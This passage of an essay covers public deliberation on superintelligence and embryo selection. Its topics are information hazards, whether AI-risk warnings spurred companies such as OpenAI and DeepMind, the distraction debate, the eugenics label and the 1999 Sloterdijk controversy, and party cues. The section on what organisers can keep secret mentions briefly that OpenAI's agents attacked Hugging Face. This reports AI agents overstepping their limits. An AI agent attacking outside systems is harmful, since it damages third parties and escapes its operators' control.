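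### How true information can do damage

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He lists more than thirty kinds, with examples ranging from weapon blueprints to spoilers for football matches. The most familiar kind is the data hazard, in which specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.

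An idea hazard is a general idea that can do harm even without technical details. In the 1930s, the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb was perhaps all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needed. Proof that somebody has already succeeded is even more useful, because imitators then know their effort will not be wasted.

An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the data are already public. Suppose a terrorist could choose among a thousand methods of attack and would need a month to investigate each one, or 83 years for all of them. If a panel of experts publishes a list of the three methods that existing defences cannot stop, it saves him nearly all of that work. Bostrom points out that the more effectively defenders focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy.

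Warnings about superintelligence can work in the same way. In the spring of 2026, Stuart Russell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" over everyone else, according to ABC News. An ambitious investor could take this as a reason to hurry, though Russell thinks it calls for caution.

Secrecy is also risky, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

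### Did the warnings recruit the builders?

There is good evidence that people who feared superintelligence helped to start the companies now trying to build it. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprinted New York Times profile of Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports that in 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, a London start-up, to Peter Thiel, who became its first major investor. Google bought DeepMind four years later. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Yudkowsky also wrote a long Harry Potter story to spread his way of thinking, and according to the profile, employees of the leading AI companies still say it inspired their choice of career.

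Musk's testimony fits this account. He and Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 after weeks of discussing their fears about AI (Fortune, 2026). Musk told the court that Google then dominated AI in funding, computing power and staff, and that OpenAI was meant as a "counterpoint" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). He had an interest in saying so, since he was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission. But Altman, his opponent in the case, has also said that OpenAI aimed to develop AGI safely and for everyone's benefit.

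A warning about a technology can lead someone to start a company to build it. The founder reasons that somebody will build it anyway, that the wrong builder would be a disaster, and that a careful person should therefore get there first. Every founder can reason this way about the others. New Humanist describes a trend among AI leaders of trusting their own future superintelligence to save humanity while expecting a rival's to destroy it. In 2016 Musk accused DeepMind of wanting one mind to rule the world. He now says that his own company, xAI, can be trusted to develop superintelligence.

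It is harder to tell whether the warnings sped up AI as a whole. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) say in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that there is no evidence that talk of human extinction increased investment. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for why funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Their explanation also leaves out that fear of Google's AI contributed to ChatGPT, if that fear helped to create OpenAI.

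Other developers might have produced something similar a little later. DeepMind's founders were trying to build advanced AI before they met Thiel, and Google already had the researchers. Warnings can also deter investors. A speaker in the podcast episode *EP 7* recalls that, shortly before OpenAI began, some AI researchers felt threatened by public warnings because they expected funding to suffer. The evidence shows that warnings influenced particular founders, but not by how many months or years they sped up AI development.

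This history is also a poor argument against public debate, because the warnings that mattered most were given in private, through an introduction to an investor and a few weeks of talk between two entrepreneurs. The public began to worry much later, when the companies already existed. According to YouGov figures in New Humanist, the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023.

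An attention hazard also shrinks as more people pay attention. In 2010, telling one rich person about superintelligence could get a company started. In 2026, six technology companies signed an accord on the subject at the White House, so an assembly of a hundred citizens would tell potential builders almost nothing they don't already know. The same is true of selecting embryos for intelligence, which Nucleus has advertised in the New York subway. Avoiding public debate would now mainly keep these subjects from people who have no part in building or buying the technology, while developers, investors and clinics kept making the decisions.

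### Fear and bad laws

A public that takes the warnings seriously may also panic. New Humanist warns that people frightened of superintelligence may accept emergency powers and suspended freedoms, which may outlast the fear. It notes that Thiel, who has invested in several AI companies, was among the first to warn against overregulation driven by fear. But the article still calls for more openness, with legislators debating new laws in public, limiting their scope and making them reversible. It also criticises decisions taken behind closed doors. For example, neither Britain's nor America's official AI safety institute was set up by legislation.

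When the profile's author asked Yudkowsky whether his followers might turn to violence, he answered that it would be foolish for humanity to go extinct because it refused to discuss the threat for fear of what somebody might do. His answer is persuasive if the threat is as large as he believes. People who consider the threat remote have less reason to accept the risk of violence, but they too would need a discussion to show that they are right.

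### Asking which lives to select

Merely asking some questions can do harm. If a government convened an assembly on whether a religious minority should keep the right to vote, members of that minority could reasonably feel insulted even if the assembly backed them unanimously. They would have had to argue for a right that everyone else takes for granted, and their neighbours would have learned that it was negotiable. Some disability scholars and critics of eugenics see debates about embryo selection similarly. When the public discusses whether parents should avoid having deaf children, deaf people may hear a discussion of whether they themselves should have been born.

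One mechanism in Bostrom's typology, the norm hazard, could explain such damage. Many norms survive because people expect one another to keep them, and merely questioning one can weaken it and others connected with it. If equal respect for disabled people is such a norm, a debate could weaken it even if it led to no new laws.

In 2022, a citizens' jury of people with personal experience of genetic disease considered embryo editing. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) records concerns among some participants that opening a debate about the law could itself harm disabled people and worsen society's judgement of what it means to be disabled. One witness, Esther Fox, told the jurors that editing threatens disabled people's identity and that what counts as a "serious" condition is highly subjective. Even one juror's view of their own condition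 varied. At 16, just after the diagnosis, the juror would have wanted it gone. At nearly 50, the juror described a happy life and would not remove the condition, but added that the answer might be different a week before the next operation.

The disability scholar Jackie Leach Scully gave evidence to this jury and to an Australian one. The UNSW Disability Innovation Institute's *The Australian Citizens' Jury on Genome Editing* (2021) lists questions she raised at the latter, including whether the promise of "correcting" genes would make people less tolerant of difference and less willing to support disabled people and their families, and whether parents under social pressure to use editing would really be choosing freely. These questions are about a society that has accepted editing rather than one that is only discussing it, and Scully evidently thought the discussion worth joining.

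Researchers could test the jurors' fear about the debate itself by measuring attitudes to disabled people before and after a jury, both among its members and among people who follow the news about it. If attitudes worsened, organisers would have a strong reason to change the question or abandon the exercise.

The main reply to this argument is that refusing to debate does not stop private clinics. The British jurors expected people with enough money to seek editing abroad regardless of British law, and expected some groups to start lobbying soon for a change in the law. Some wondered whether the slippery slope had already begun with embryo testing. In the United States, companies tell the public every day that some embryos are better than others, and without a wider debate, disabled people have fewer chances to answer them.

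This reply justifies a debate about clinics and companies, but not about every question. If a company insulted a religious minority, a government could restrain the company without asking citizens to vote on the minority's worth. Organisers of an assembly could similarly choose questions that don't require ranking anyone's life, such as what companies may advertise, whether public money should pay for selection, and what support families of disabled children should receive. An assembly asked which conditions are bad enough to prevent would have to rank lives.

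The jurors' own remedy shows how hard that question is to avoid. To protect disabled people, they wanted strict limits on which conditions doctors could edit, and a clear framework for identifying them. Somebody would have to draw up a list of those conditions, and people with a listed condition would learn that the state considered it worth eliminating. One juror also doubted that any list would stay fixed: "Once extreme is 'edited out' the less extreme becomes extreme". Selection for intelligence needs no list of diseases, but debating it could demean people with intellectual disabilities in much the same way.

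### Does talk of superintelligence crowd out present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, cites it as one of several complaints that extinction was getting too much attention. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called talk of extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. In 2024 she and Émile Torres again argued that it draws attention away from present harms. The House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from immediate problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

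Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in steps. Talk of extinction is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they call for self-regulation.
- It helps companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

The argument is that if debate about extinction risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today, such as biased decisions and lost privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk. They add that extra investment could also pay for work on present problems.

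Critics writing about the global South also question whose fears count. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the North treat their own possible extinction as the greatest risk while ignoring "actual suffering" elsewhere. It cites the misinformation that Kenya suffered even before chatbots. An assembly recruited only in California or London could easily make the same mistake.

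The distraction argument also applies to genetics. Some British jurors feared that money for embryo editing would reduce research into treatments for people who already have a rare disease. The worry is stronger here because both kinds of research draw on a limited budget.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were and how great their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on ratings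 of *immediate* harms. If the distraction argument is right, the numbers should be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six numbers are positive. After correction for the many hypotheses in the study, only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant. The drop of 0.42 narrowly misses the usual threshold and did not recur. The two impact results have a simple average of about -0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a small distraction even if it were real. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

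The experiments measured what people worry about after one reading. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about every harm at once, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly finds that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

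*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and asked each to pick the three areas of greatest concern for 2025–2030 from a list of 24. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each area.

| Area of risk | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
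| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

The experts clearly have not forgotten disinformation, a present harm. But the survey cannot show what they would have chosen if nobody had warned them about superintelligence, or whether governments spend money in the same proportions.

Political documents from 2026 give mixed evidence. The Pro-Human AI Declaration combines limits on superintelligence with the protection of children, so its organisers evidently thought the two causes could help each other. But none of the four layers of control in the White House accord deals with discrimination or lost jobs. Critics would expect this omission, though a president hostile to regulation might have left those subjects out anyway.

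*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts would find it harder to respond to a pandemic or to an AI system out of control. On this view, countering disinformation also helps reduce existential risk.

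Yudkowsky accepts that some present harms are real but refuses to focus on them. He compares himself with Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and says Szilard should not have devoted himself to the "Radium Girls", factory workers who developed radiation poisoning from painting watch dials. The comparison is a good defence of one person's choice of work, but a society can work on several problems at once, and would have been wrong to neglect the factory workers while it worried about bombs. Similarly, one assembly can consider superintelligence while another considers AI in hiring or policing, provided the first does not use up the whole budget.

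### What organisers can keep secret

Most information that is dangerous in itself is of little use to people deciding whether to build a technology. An assembly on superintelligence should know that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, how many took part and how the company found out, but it does not need the code they used. If members ask whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a witness can describe the tests and how much help the system gave without revealing the recipe. There is even less to hide in genetics, where error rates, prices and the accuracy of predictions are safe to publish, and the main things to protect are families' medical records.

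Unpublished ideas are harder to handle. Suppose a researcher knows a way to train dangerous AI on ordinary computers. An assembly considering a ban on large data centres would need to know that such a method might exist, because it could make the ban useless. But explaining the method in public would let others use it. The researcher could instead tell the members that enforcement might fail within a few years and let vetted specialists check her reasons. This compromise would still reveal that there is something to look for.

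Somebody must also decide what to withhold, and insiders have reasons to withhold too much. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them. An AI company could label an embarrassing test result hazardous, and a clinic could call its failure rate a trade secret. A reviewer with no stake in the technology should therefore decide what to withhold and publish a general description of it, so that members know what they have not seen.

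Some privacy can improve a debate. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which found that members of its interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. The British jurors had a rule that what people said in the room stayed there. Organisers can publish the evidence, the votes and the reasons on each side without naming who said what. This makes it easier for members to change their minds or speak about their own illnesses.

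Bostrom ends with two possible responses to information hazards. One is to keep almost unlimited freedom of inquiry and speech, because exceptions could weaken the habit of telling the truth. The other is to choose more carefully which research to promote or impede. Scholars tend to favour their own fields, so he suggests that the second response would require outsiders to join the deliberations and might give democratic processes more influence over research.

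## How the association with eugenics shapes debate on genetic enhancement

People who defend choosing embryos for intelligence are soon asked whether that is eugenics. The question is fair, because eugenics is the aim of improving a population's heredity, and governments once pursued it by sterilising people against their will and, in Germany, by killing them. But asking it can also end a discussion before anyone has said what is wrong with the proposal.

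### From popular cause to taboo

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, from the Greek for "good birth". *Can ‘eugenics’ be defended?* (Veit, Anomaly and colleagues, 2021) explains that he meant both the study of heredity and the use parents could make of it.

Before the Second World War, eugenics had supporters in every political camp. Quillette's *Should We Use Genetic Technology to Boost Human Intelligence?*, an article in favour of enhancement, lists conservatives, socialists, feminists and opponents of birth control among them. These supporters agreed that behaviour is partly inherited and that society would gain if traits such as health and intelligence became more common. They disagreed about the means. Some wanted only to inform parents, while others wanted the state to pay or compel them.

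Many legislatures authorised compulsory sterilisation. Indiana passed the first such law in 1907, and the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927. American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had classed as "feeble-minded". In Sweden, a Social Democratic government introduced a sterilisation law in 1934. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a 1933 law, so Quillette's figure of "tens of thousands" for Europe and the United States together is far too low. In 1939 the Nazis began to murder disabled people. They had killed about 70,000 in gas chambers by August 1941, and some of the staff later ran death camps for Jews.

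The scientists who signed a 1939 manifesto on improving the world's population endorsed only voluntary sterilisation, along with contraception and abortion, and hoped for an end to racial prejudice. Their manifesto shows that eugenicists held differing views, but the signatories did not write the laws.

After the war, governments continued to practise eugenics even as scientists stopped using the word. The journal *Annals of Eugenics* became *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954, but Sweden and several American states continued to sterilise people into the 1970s.

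### The lecture at Elmau

In July 1999 the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk gave a lecture called "Rules for the Human Zoo" at Elmau castle in Bavaria. According to Peacock's *Philosophical Rumblings in the German Republic*, he argued that humanists had tried for centuries to tame people by making them read good books. Mass media had ended the influence of books, he argued, so something else would have to do the taming. He also claimed that humanism had always involved selection, because a literate elite formed everyone else in its own image. In future, he said, people would have to agree on a code for "anthropotechnics", his word for the techniques with which humans shape humans. He asked whether anthropotechnics might one day include a genetic reform of the species and a general move to prenatal selection.

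He proposed no programme, but he chose inflammatory words. He spoke of *Züchtung* (breeding) and of *Selektion*, where a German would now normally say *Auswahl*. At Auschwitz, *Selektion* was the procedure by which SS doctors decided who went to the gas chambers. The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat wrote that he could not hear the word in this context without thinking of the ramp at Auschwitz. Radical Philosophy's *Flirting with fascism* reports that he also argued that selection by breeding and selection by extermination have a shared history in Germany, and that nobody can keep them apart without examining that history.

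According to *Die Sloterdijk-Debatte* (Thies, 1999), Sloterdijk had presented the same text in Basel some years earlier, and it drew little reaction. This time newspapers reported that something monstrous had happened, without saying exactly what. On 2 September Thomas Assheuer, an editor at the weekly *Die Zeit*, accused Sloterdijk of wanting a group of philosophers and geneticists to revise the human species by breeding, free of democratic control. Jungle World reported that the magazine *Der Spiegel* wrote of a "fascist horror vision".

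### Habermas's part

A week later Sloterdijk replied in *Die Zeit* with two open letters. In one, he told Assheuer that he had raised questions and that journalists had turned them into prescriptions. In the other, he accused Jürgen Habermas, the most respected philosopher in Germany, of directing the campaign by sending pirated copies of the lecture to journalists. "You have talked about me with numerous people, never with me," he wrote.

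The accusation hurt because Habermas was best known for his theory that a political decision is legitimate only if it takes account of everyone's publicly stated arguments, in a discussion where only the better argument counts. He answered in *Die Zeit* on 16 September, dismissing the alleged conspiracy as an "amusing ghost story" and denying that Sloterdijk was the harmless bioethicist he claimed to be. He also alluded to a Nazi marching song, and Thies thought this went too far.

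On the same day, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed a facsimile of the opening of a letter in which Habermas urged Assheuer to write a critical article, according to Vanheeswijck (2000). Van Tuinen (2011), who sympathises with Sloterdijk, writes in *Transgenous Philosophy* that Habermas had at first denied that the letter existed. By the end of the month, Habermas and Sloterdijk were accusing each other of fascism or fascist methods, Karacs (1999) told British readers in *Anger as philosopher revives vocabulary of Third Reich*.

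Habermas was entitled to think Sloterdijk's lecture dangerous and to tell journalists so. But by his own theory, he should have argued against it in public and given Sloterdijk a chance to answer. Sloterdijk did little to improve the debate when he declared that Habermas's whole school of thought had died on the day Assheuer's article appeared.

### What became of the question

The dispute filled at least eight German newspapers and magazines, and made the front page twice. Graumann (2000), in *Experts on philosophical reflection in public discourse*, analysed the articles and found five topics:

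- whether Sloterdijk had read Heidegger, Nietzsche and Plato correctly
- whether the row was damaging the image of philosophy
- whether his dislike of Habermas belonged in the newspapers
- whether he wanted to free Germans from their history
- whether the "breeding" of human beings deserved serious discussion

The papers discussed other topics more than breeding. Hardly any biologists or specialists in applied ethics took part in the debate. Nobody mentioned the protection of embryos, the rights of the future child or the wishes of parents, although academics who studied embryo testing discussed little else. The journalist Oliver Tolmein complained in *Patentierte Trips und andere Manipulationen* (1999) that actual gene technology was more modern and more dangerous than Sloterdijk.

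A few contributors did address the question, and Vanheeswijck singles out two who reached opposite conclusions. Rüdiger Safranski, a biographer of Heidegger, suggested that people might have a "right to chance", a right to be born with traits nobody had planned. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied to worries of this kind that people shudder at genetic engineering because they fear no longer knowing what is wrong, not because they recognise a wrong. Their moral habits assume that nobody is responsible for a person's genes. Dworkin thought that if people become able to choose genes, refusing the responsibility would be cowardly.

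Sloterdijk also had a position that the others could have discussed. In his letter to Assheuer, he drew the moral line between medical improvement for individuals, which he considered legitimate, and biological policy for groups, which he did not. If he had stated this in July, he would have been much harder to accuse of planning a master race, but by September readers were following the scandal instead.

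The charge of fascism therefore diverted the debate in 1999, but it did not stop it for long. Habermas published his own objection to designing children two years later. Germans also argued about whether to allow the testing of IVF embryos for disease, which their law then prohibited. This question was narrower and more practical than the lecture's, and it was clearer what was being proposed. A state bioethics commission and the medical profession proposed allowing the tests in certain cases, the Catholic bishops condemned them as eugenic, and in 2011 parliament permitted them for serious hereditary disease.

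### The argument over the word

In 2018 the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly published the article "Defending eugenics". Critics started petitions against it and called for his university to dismiss him. Three years later he argued in a paper with Peter Singer, Nicholas Agar and three others that people often accept the label "eugenicist" as a substitute for an argument.

Some writers define eugenics broadly, as any decision meant to improve the genes of a child or a community, and argue that almost everyone supports some form of it. Most pregnant women in the West have tests for genetic disorders, and on this definition anyone who accepts such testing is a eugenicist. Many countries forbid cousins to marry, partly because their children are more likely to be ill. Health services also offer genetic counselling to ethnic groups with high rates of Tay-Sachs or sickle cell disease.

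If one word covers both genetic counselling and forced sterilisation, then learning that a practice is eugenic gives almost no reason to reject it. That supports their complaint about the label, but it also means that people can accept prenatal testing without accepting selection for intelligence. The authors also compare choosing an embryo with avoiding alcohol in pregnancy, since both reduce the chance that a child will have a serious cognitive disability. The results are comparable, but the methods differ because a woman who stops drinking protects a child she is already carrying, whereas a couple who choose between embryos decide which child to have.

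Veit and colleagues want the history of eugenics to be remembered, and they say that using the word encourages caution. They borrow Agar's distinction between slavery, which is wrong in every instance, and eugenics, which is "morally problematic" because it includes both good and bad practices and will probably always carry a risk of repeating the old errors. One of the six authors has type 1 diabetes and supports efforts to prevent the disease, even though he would lose the fellowship of others with his condition if there were no new cases, and drug companies would have less reason to improve his treatment.

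In 2019 the philosopher Robert Wilson replied to Anomaly with "Eugenics Undefended", which disputed nearly every premise of Anomaly's article. Wilson had worked with survivors of the sterilisation programme that the Canadian province of Alberta ran until 1972. He thinks the habit of sorting people into those who should and should not be born outlived the sterilisation laws. He therefore wanted anyone who defends eugenics in print to engage with its history and with the scholars who study it. Veit and colleagues suspect that critics will call this engagement sufficient only when advocates change their minds. Critics might do that, but a journal can ask an author to discuss the relevant history without requiring a particular conclusion.

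The Center for Genetics and Society (2025), a campaign group in California, criticizes companies, rather than philosophers, for continuing eugenic ideas. It concedes that firms selling genetic predictions would almost certainly reject racial hierarchies. But these firms present embryo selection as a good investment for families and for the nation, which the group believes revives the early eugenicists' claim that having "better babies" is a civic duty.

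The group's blog, Biopolitical Times, also objects to defining eugenics as state interference alone, as Peter Visscher and his co-authors did in their 2025 *Nature* article on editing many genes at once. One co-author, Julian Savulescu, had written in an earlier paper that "eugenic selection of embryos is now possible", referring to selection by parents. Under the narrow definition, a private clinic cannot practise eugenics, so the definition does not address the concern that private choices could add up to something similar.

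### When a resemblance is evidence

A resemblance to eugenics counts against a proposal when the two share a feature that helped cause the harm eugenics did. Suppose a government plans to cut support for disabled children whose parents declined embryo testing. Officials would be deciding that parents should have prevented certain births, and punishing families who disagreed. Supporters of eugenic sterilisation laws also argued that some people cost the public too much, and officials used those laws against people who were poor or merely inconvenient. An opponent who compares the plan to eugenics is citing evidence of how officials use such power.

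Suppose a couple both carry the mutation for Tay-Sachs, which destroys a child's nervous system and usually kills by about age five. Each child they conceive has a one in four chance of the disease, so they use IVF and implant an unaffected embryo. Someone who objects that the Nazis also wanted fewer hereditary illnesses is committing a fallacy. Nearly every doctor shares that wish, and the Nazi programme was monstrous because it sterilised and killed people. Similarly, many people accept voluntary euthanasia even though Hitler's regime used the word "euthanasia" for murder. There may be good objections to the couple's choice that do not depend on the Nazi comparison, such as the belief that embryos have a right to life.

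Selecting for intelligence falls between these cases. Nobody forces parents to do it, but they would be ranking possible children by the trait that officials once used to pick people for sterilisation. Advocates often answer that the absence of force settles the matter. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, a February 2026 essay by TsviBT, calls that analysis shallow, even though TsviBT wants parents to have the technology. The history supports this criticism. At American fairs in the 1910s and 1920s, judges gave prizes for "better babies" and "fitter families". The contests were voluntary, but they taught visitors to rank families by heredity while states were passing sterilisation laws.

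Given this history, people deliberating over a proposal for genetic enhancement could ask whether parents who decline would lose insurance or benefits, whether companies may advertise selection as a duty, and who decides what counts as better. Graumann observes that when Germans mention Nazi medicine in such debates, they are usually warning that science and politics could violate human rights again, though not necessarily in the same way. That is a good reason to examine a proposal closely, but people may still approve it after doing so.

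### An empty place on the London agenda

Enhancement was not on the agenda of the Third International Summit on Human Genome Editing, held at the Francis Crick Institute in London in March 2023, according to The Hastings Center's *What Happened to Concerns About Human Enhancement?*, an essay by researchers who observed the meeting. Yet protesters outside handed out pamphlets headed "Stop Designer Babies", and an exhibition at the institute asked visitors to rate the use of gene editing to enhance people, on a scale from "No way" to "Bring it on".

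Speakers raised enhancement anyway. Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the organising committee, asked in the opening session whether it could ever be reasonable, and said that the people in the room could not answer this without the public. Kelly Ormond, the only speaker to discuss it at length, predicted that editing would "slide right into enhancement quicker than we think". Fyodor Urnov told a questioner that nobody could prevent editing from eventually being used to enhance living people. The committee's closing summary did not mention enhancement. While reading aloud a sentence about clinics that offer unproven treatments, Lovell-Badge remarked that perhaps they should have added "or for enhancement", but they had written it in a hurry.

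The essay offers explanations other than the association with eugenics. The organisers wanted to focus on making new treatments for diseases such as sickle cell available worldwide. He Jiankui's edited babies had dominated the previous summit, in 2018, and the line between treatment and enhancement is hard to draw. A reader suggested that scientists were avoiding a subject that American religious conservatives had tied to their campaign against abortion. Wariness about eugenics may also have played a part, though nobody involved has said so.

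The omission matters because expert reports in 2017 and 2020 had said that society, not scientists, should judge enhancement. If scientists leave it off their agenda and nobody else organises the discussion, clinics and their customers will decide. The observers also warn that if scientists refuse to anticipate the use that worries people most, the public may stop trusting them to govern themselves.

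### Whether to host the subject

Online communities argue about this more openly. When TsviBT asked the Effective Altruism Forum to treat reprogenetics as a priority, one commenter in the thread *New cause area human intelligence amplification* replied that "more than enough ink has been spilled on this topic", and wanted any new post to engage with earlier discussions and take care to keep the forum welcoming to everyone. Others feared that repeated debates about eugenics would drive away members of groups that eugenicists had persecuted and damage effective altruism's health work in poor countries.

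Authors adapt to these objections. One essayist wrote "You're probably a eugenicist" partly in response to accusations against Nick Bostrom and the movement. He retitled it "Most people endorse some form of eugenics" for the forum, to suit its norms. The new title makes nearly the same claim without accusing the reader.

The objectors have a reasonable point that if a debate about genes drives out the people with most reason to fear its outcome, those who remain will agree more easily and will have heard less. Nobody appears to have measured how many people leave. The forum also kept the proposal up, and readers went on to discuss its timelines and chances of success, so the dispute about hosting it took up attention but didn't prevent the debate.

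### Changing the name

Many advocates would rather not call genetic enhancement "eugenics". The post *[Request]: Use “Epilogenics” instead of “Eugenics” in most circumstances* favours selecting embryos for intelligence, health and happiness, but objects that "eugenics" now refers both to choosing an attractive partner on a dating app and to the Holocaust. Philosophers more often write "genetic enhancement", TsviBT writes "reprogenetics", and Nucleus sells "genetic optimization".

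A new name can make a discussion clearer. "Embryo selection" describes roughly what a clinic will do, while "eugenics" does not. But "optimization" implies that there is a best result and that Nucleus can deliver it, and the evidence for the company's predictions is much too weak to support that claim. Critics suspect that a new name is simply a way to avoid the old objections. They point out that encouraging people to use a procedure has sometimes turned into pressuring them, and they ask what would prevent that this time.

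An advocate can address this suspicion by saying what the new word rules out. If "epilogenics" meant selection that no government, insurer or employer may reward or require, critics could check whether a given law or company complied. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* attempts something similar by looking for safeguards against each of the ideas that led eugenicists to commit abuses. A new name without such commitments would probably acquire the old associations within a few years.

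### Allies and opponents in American politics

In the United States, opinions on embryo selection do not follow party lines. Donald Trump's supporters include two groups of pronatalists, who want higher birth rates but disagree about how to achieve them. Technology investors and their circle welcome IVF and genetic scores. Many Christian conservatives reject IVF altogether, usually because clinics discard embryos, and prefer "restorative reproductive medicine", which claims to treat the underlying causes of infertility.

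The Center for Genetics and Society collected reports of this split in the summer and autumn of 2025. Simone Collins, a pronatalist with ties to the technology elite, used AI to help draft an executive order for the Trump administration that included medals for mothers. The Heritage Foundation urged Trump to use executive orders to encourage married heterosexual couples to have more children, but it opposed IVF, surrogacy and genetic screening as steps towards "custom lab-created babies on demand".

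On genetic screening, Heritage therefore agrees with the Center for Genetics and Society, a left-wing organisation that discusses these technologies in terms of racial and reproductive justice. This agreement does not amount to an alliance. The closest thing to one in 2026 was the coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which also objected to altering humanity but was mainly concerned with AI.

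Germany had an alliance of this kind in the 1990s. Graumann describes a grassroots movement of disabled people, women's health activists, Christian groups, opponents of abortion, and critical scientists and doctors. It put considerable pressure on the government not to sign the European convention on human rights and biomedicine, which did not clearly prohibit research on embryos, and Germany did not sign. So people with very different beliefs can stop a policy together, at least where they share a reason for alarm rooted in their country's history.

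People who agree that embryo selection is eugenics find it harder to agree on what the law should say. An opponent of abortion wants the law to protect every embryo. A women's health activist may want women to be free to end a pregnancy but fear that doctors will press them to take tests. A disabled campaigner may accept both IVF and abortion and object only to choosing against disability. The same difficulty affects the American debate. Emma McDonald Kennedy argued in *Biopolitical Times* in September 2025 that the fight over whether to expand or dismantle access to IVF has sidelined the question of how to regulate it.

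## How party and movement labels shape debate on superintelligence

Few voters have time to study AI, so many will take their opinion from politicians they already trust. A party cue is a signal that a party or political camp holds a view, and it leads followers to adopt the view and opponents to reject it. If Donald Trump calls a limit on AI a gift to China, some of his supporters will oppose the limit without reading it, and some of his opponents will start to like it. Following party cues is often sensible on subjects people can't check for themselves, but in a deliberation it takes the place of weighing reasons.

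A randomised test described in Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* suggests how strong a political cue can be. The median Trump supporter said they would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed. His opponents said they would forgo roughly $33 a month in savings to resist him. No one actually paid or gave up this money, and the test was not about AI.

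### Two experiments on how a risk divides people

The law professor Dan Kahan has studied why some dangers split the public and others don't. He sorts people by party and also by values, which he measures on two scales. One scale runs from hierarchical people, who accept differences of rank, to egalitarians. The other runs from individualists, who want the government to leave people alone, to communitarians.

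In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues asked 1,862 Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. Over 80% had heard little or nothing about it. About 1,500 read only a short definition, while the other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits and one on possible risks. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, where a higher score means the benefits outweigh the risks.

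| Group | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

The information did not change the average, but it pushed people with opposite values apart. The text mentioned no politician or party, so values alone were enough to divide them. However, the effect was small, and the gap of 0.12 between Republicans and Democrats could be due to chance. Participants also only read two paragraphs on a screen, so they could not ask questions or hear other people's answers.

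Researchers warned that nanotechnology could become as divisive as nuclear power, but it didn't. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues observed in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (2017) that no sizeable cultural group in the United States strongly objected to it. They suggested that a risk becomes divisive when people attach it to an existing quarrel, using slogans that express contempt for the other side.

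To test this, the researchers chose the Zika virus, which can damage the brains of unborn children and was not a partisan issue in the spring of 2016. Each of 2,400 Americans read one of three news stories containing the same health information. One had a neutral headline, another opened with an environmental group's warning that global warming would spread Zika, and the third opened with an anti-immigration group's warning that illegal immigrants would spread it. The table gives readers' concern about Zika, in standard deviations above or below the average.

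| Story | Egalitarian communitarians | Hierarchical individualists |
|---|---|---|
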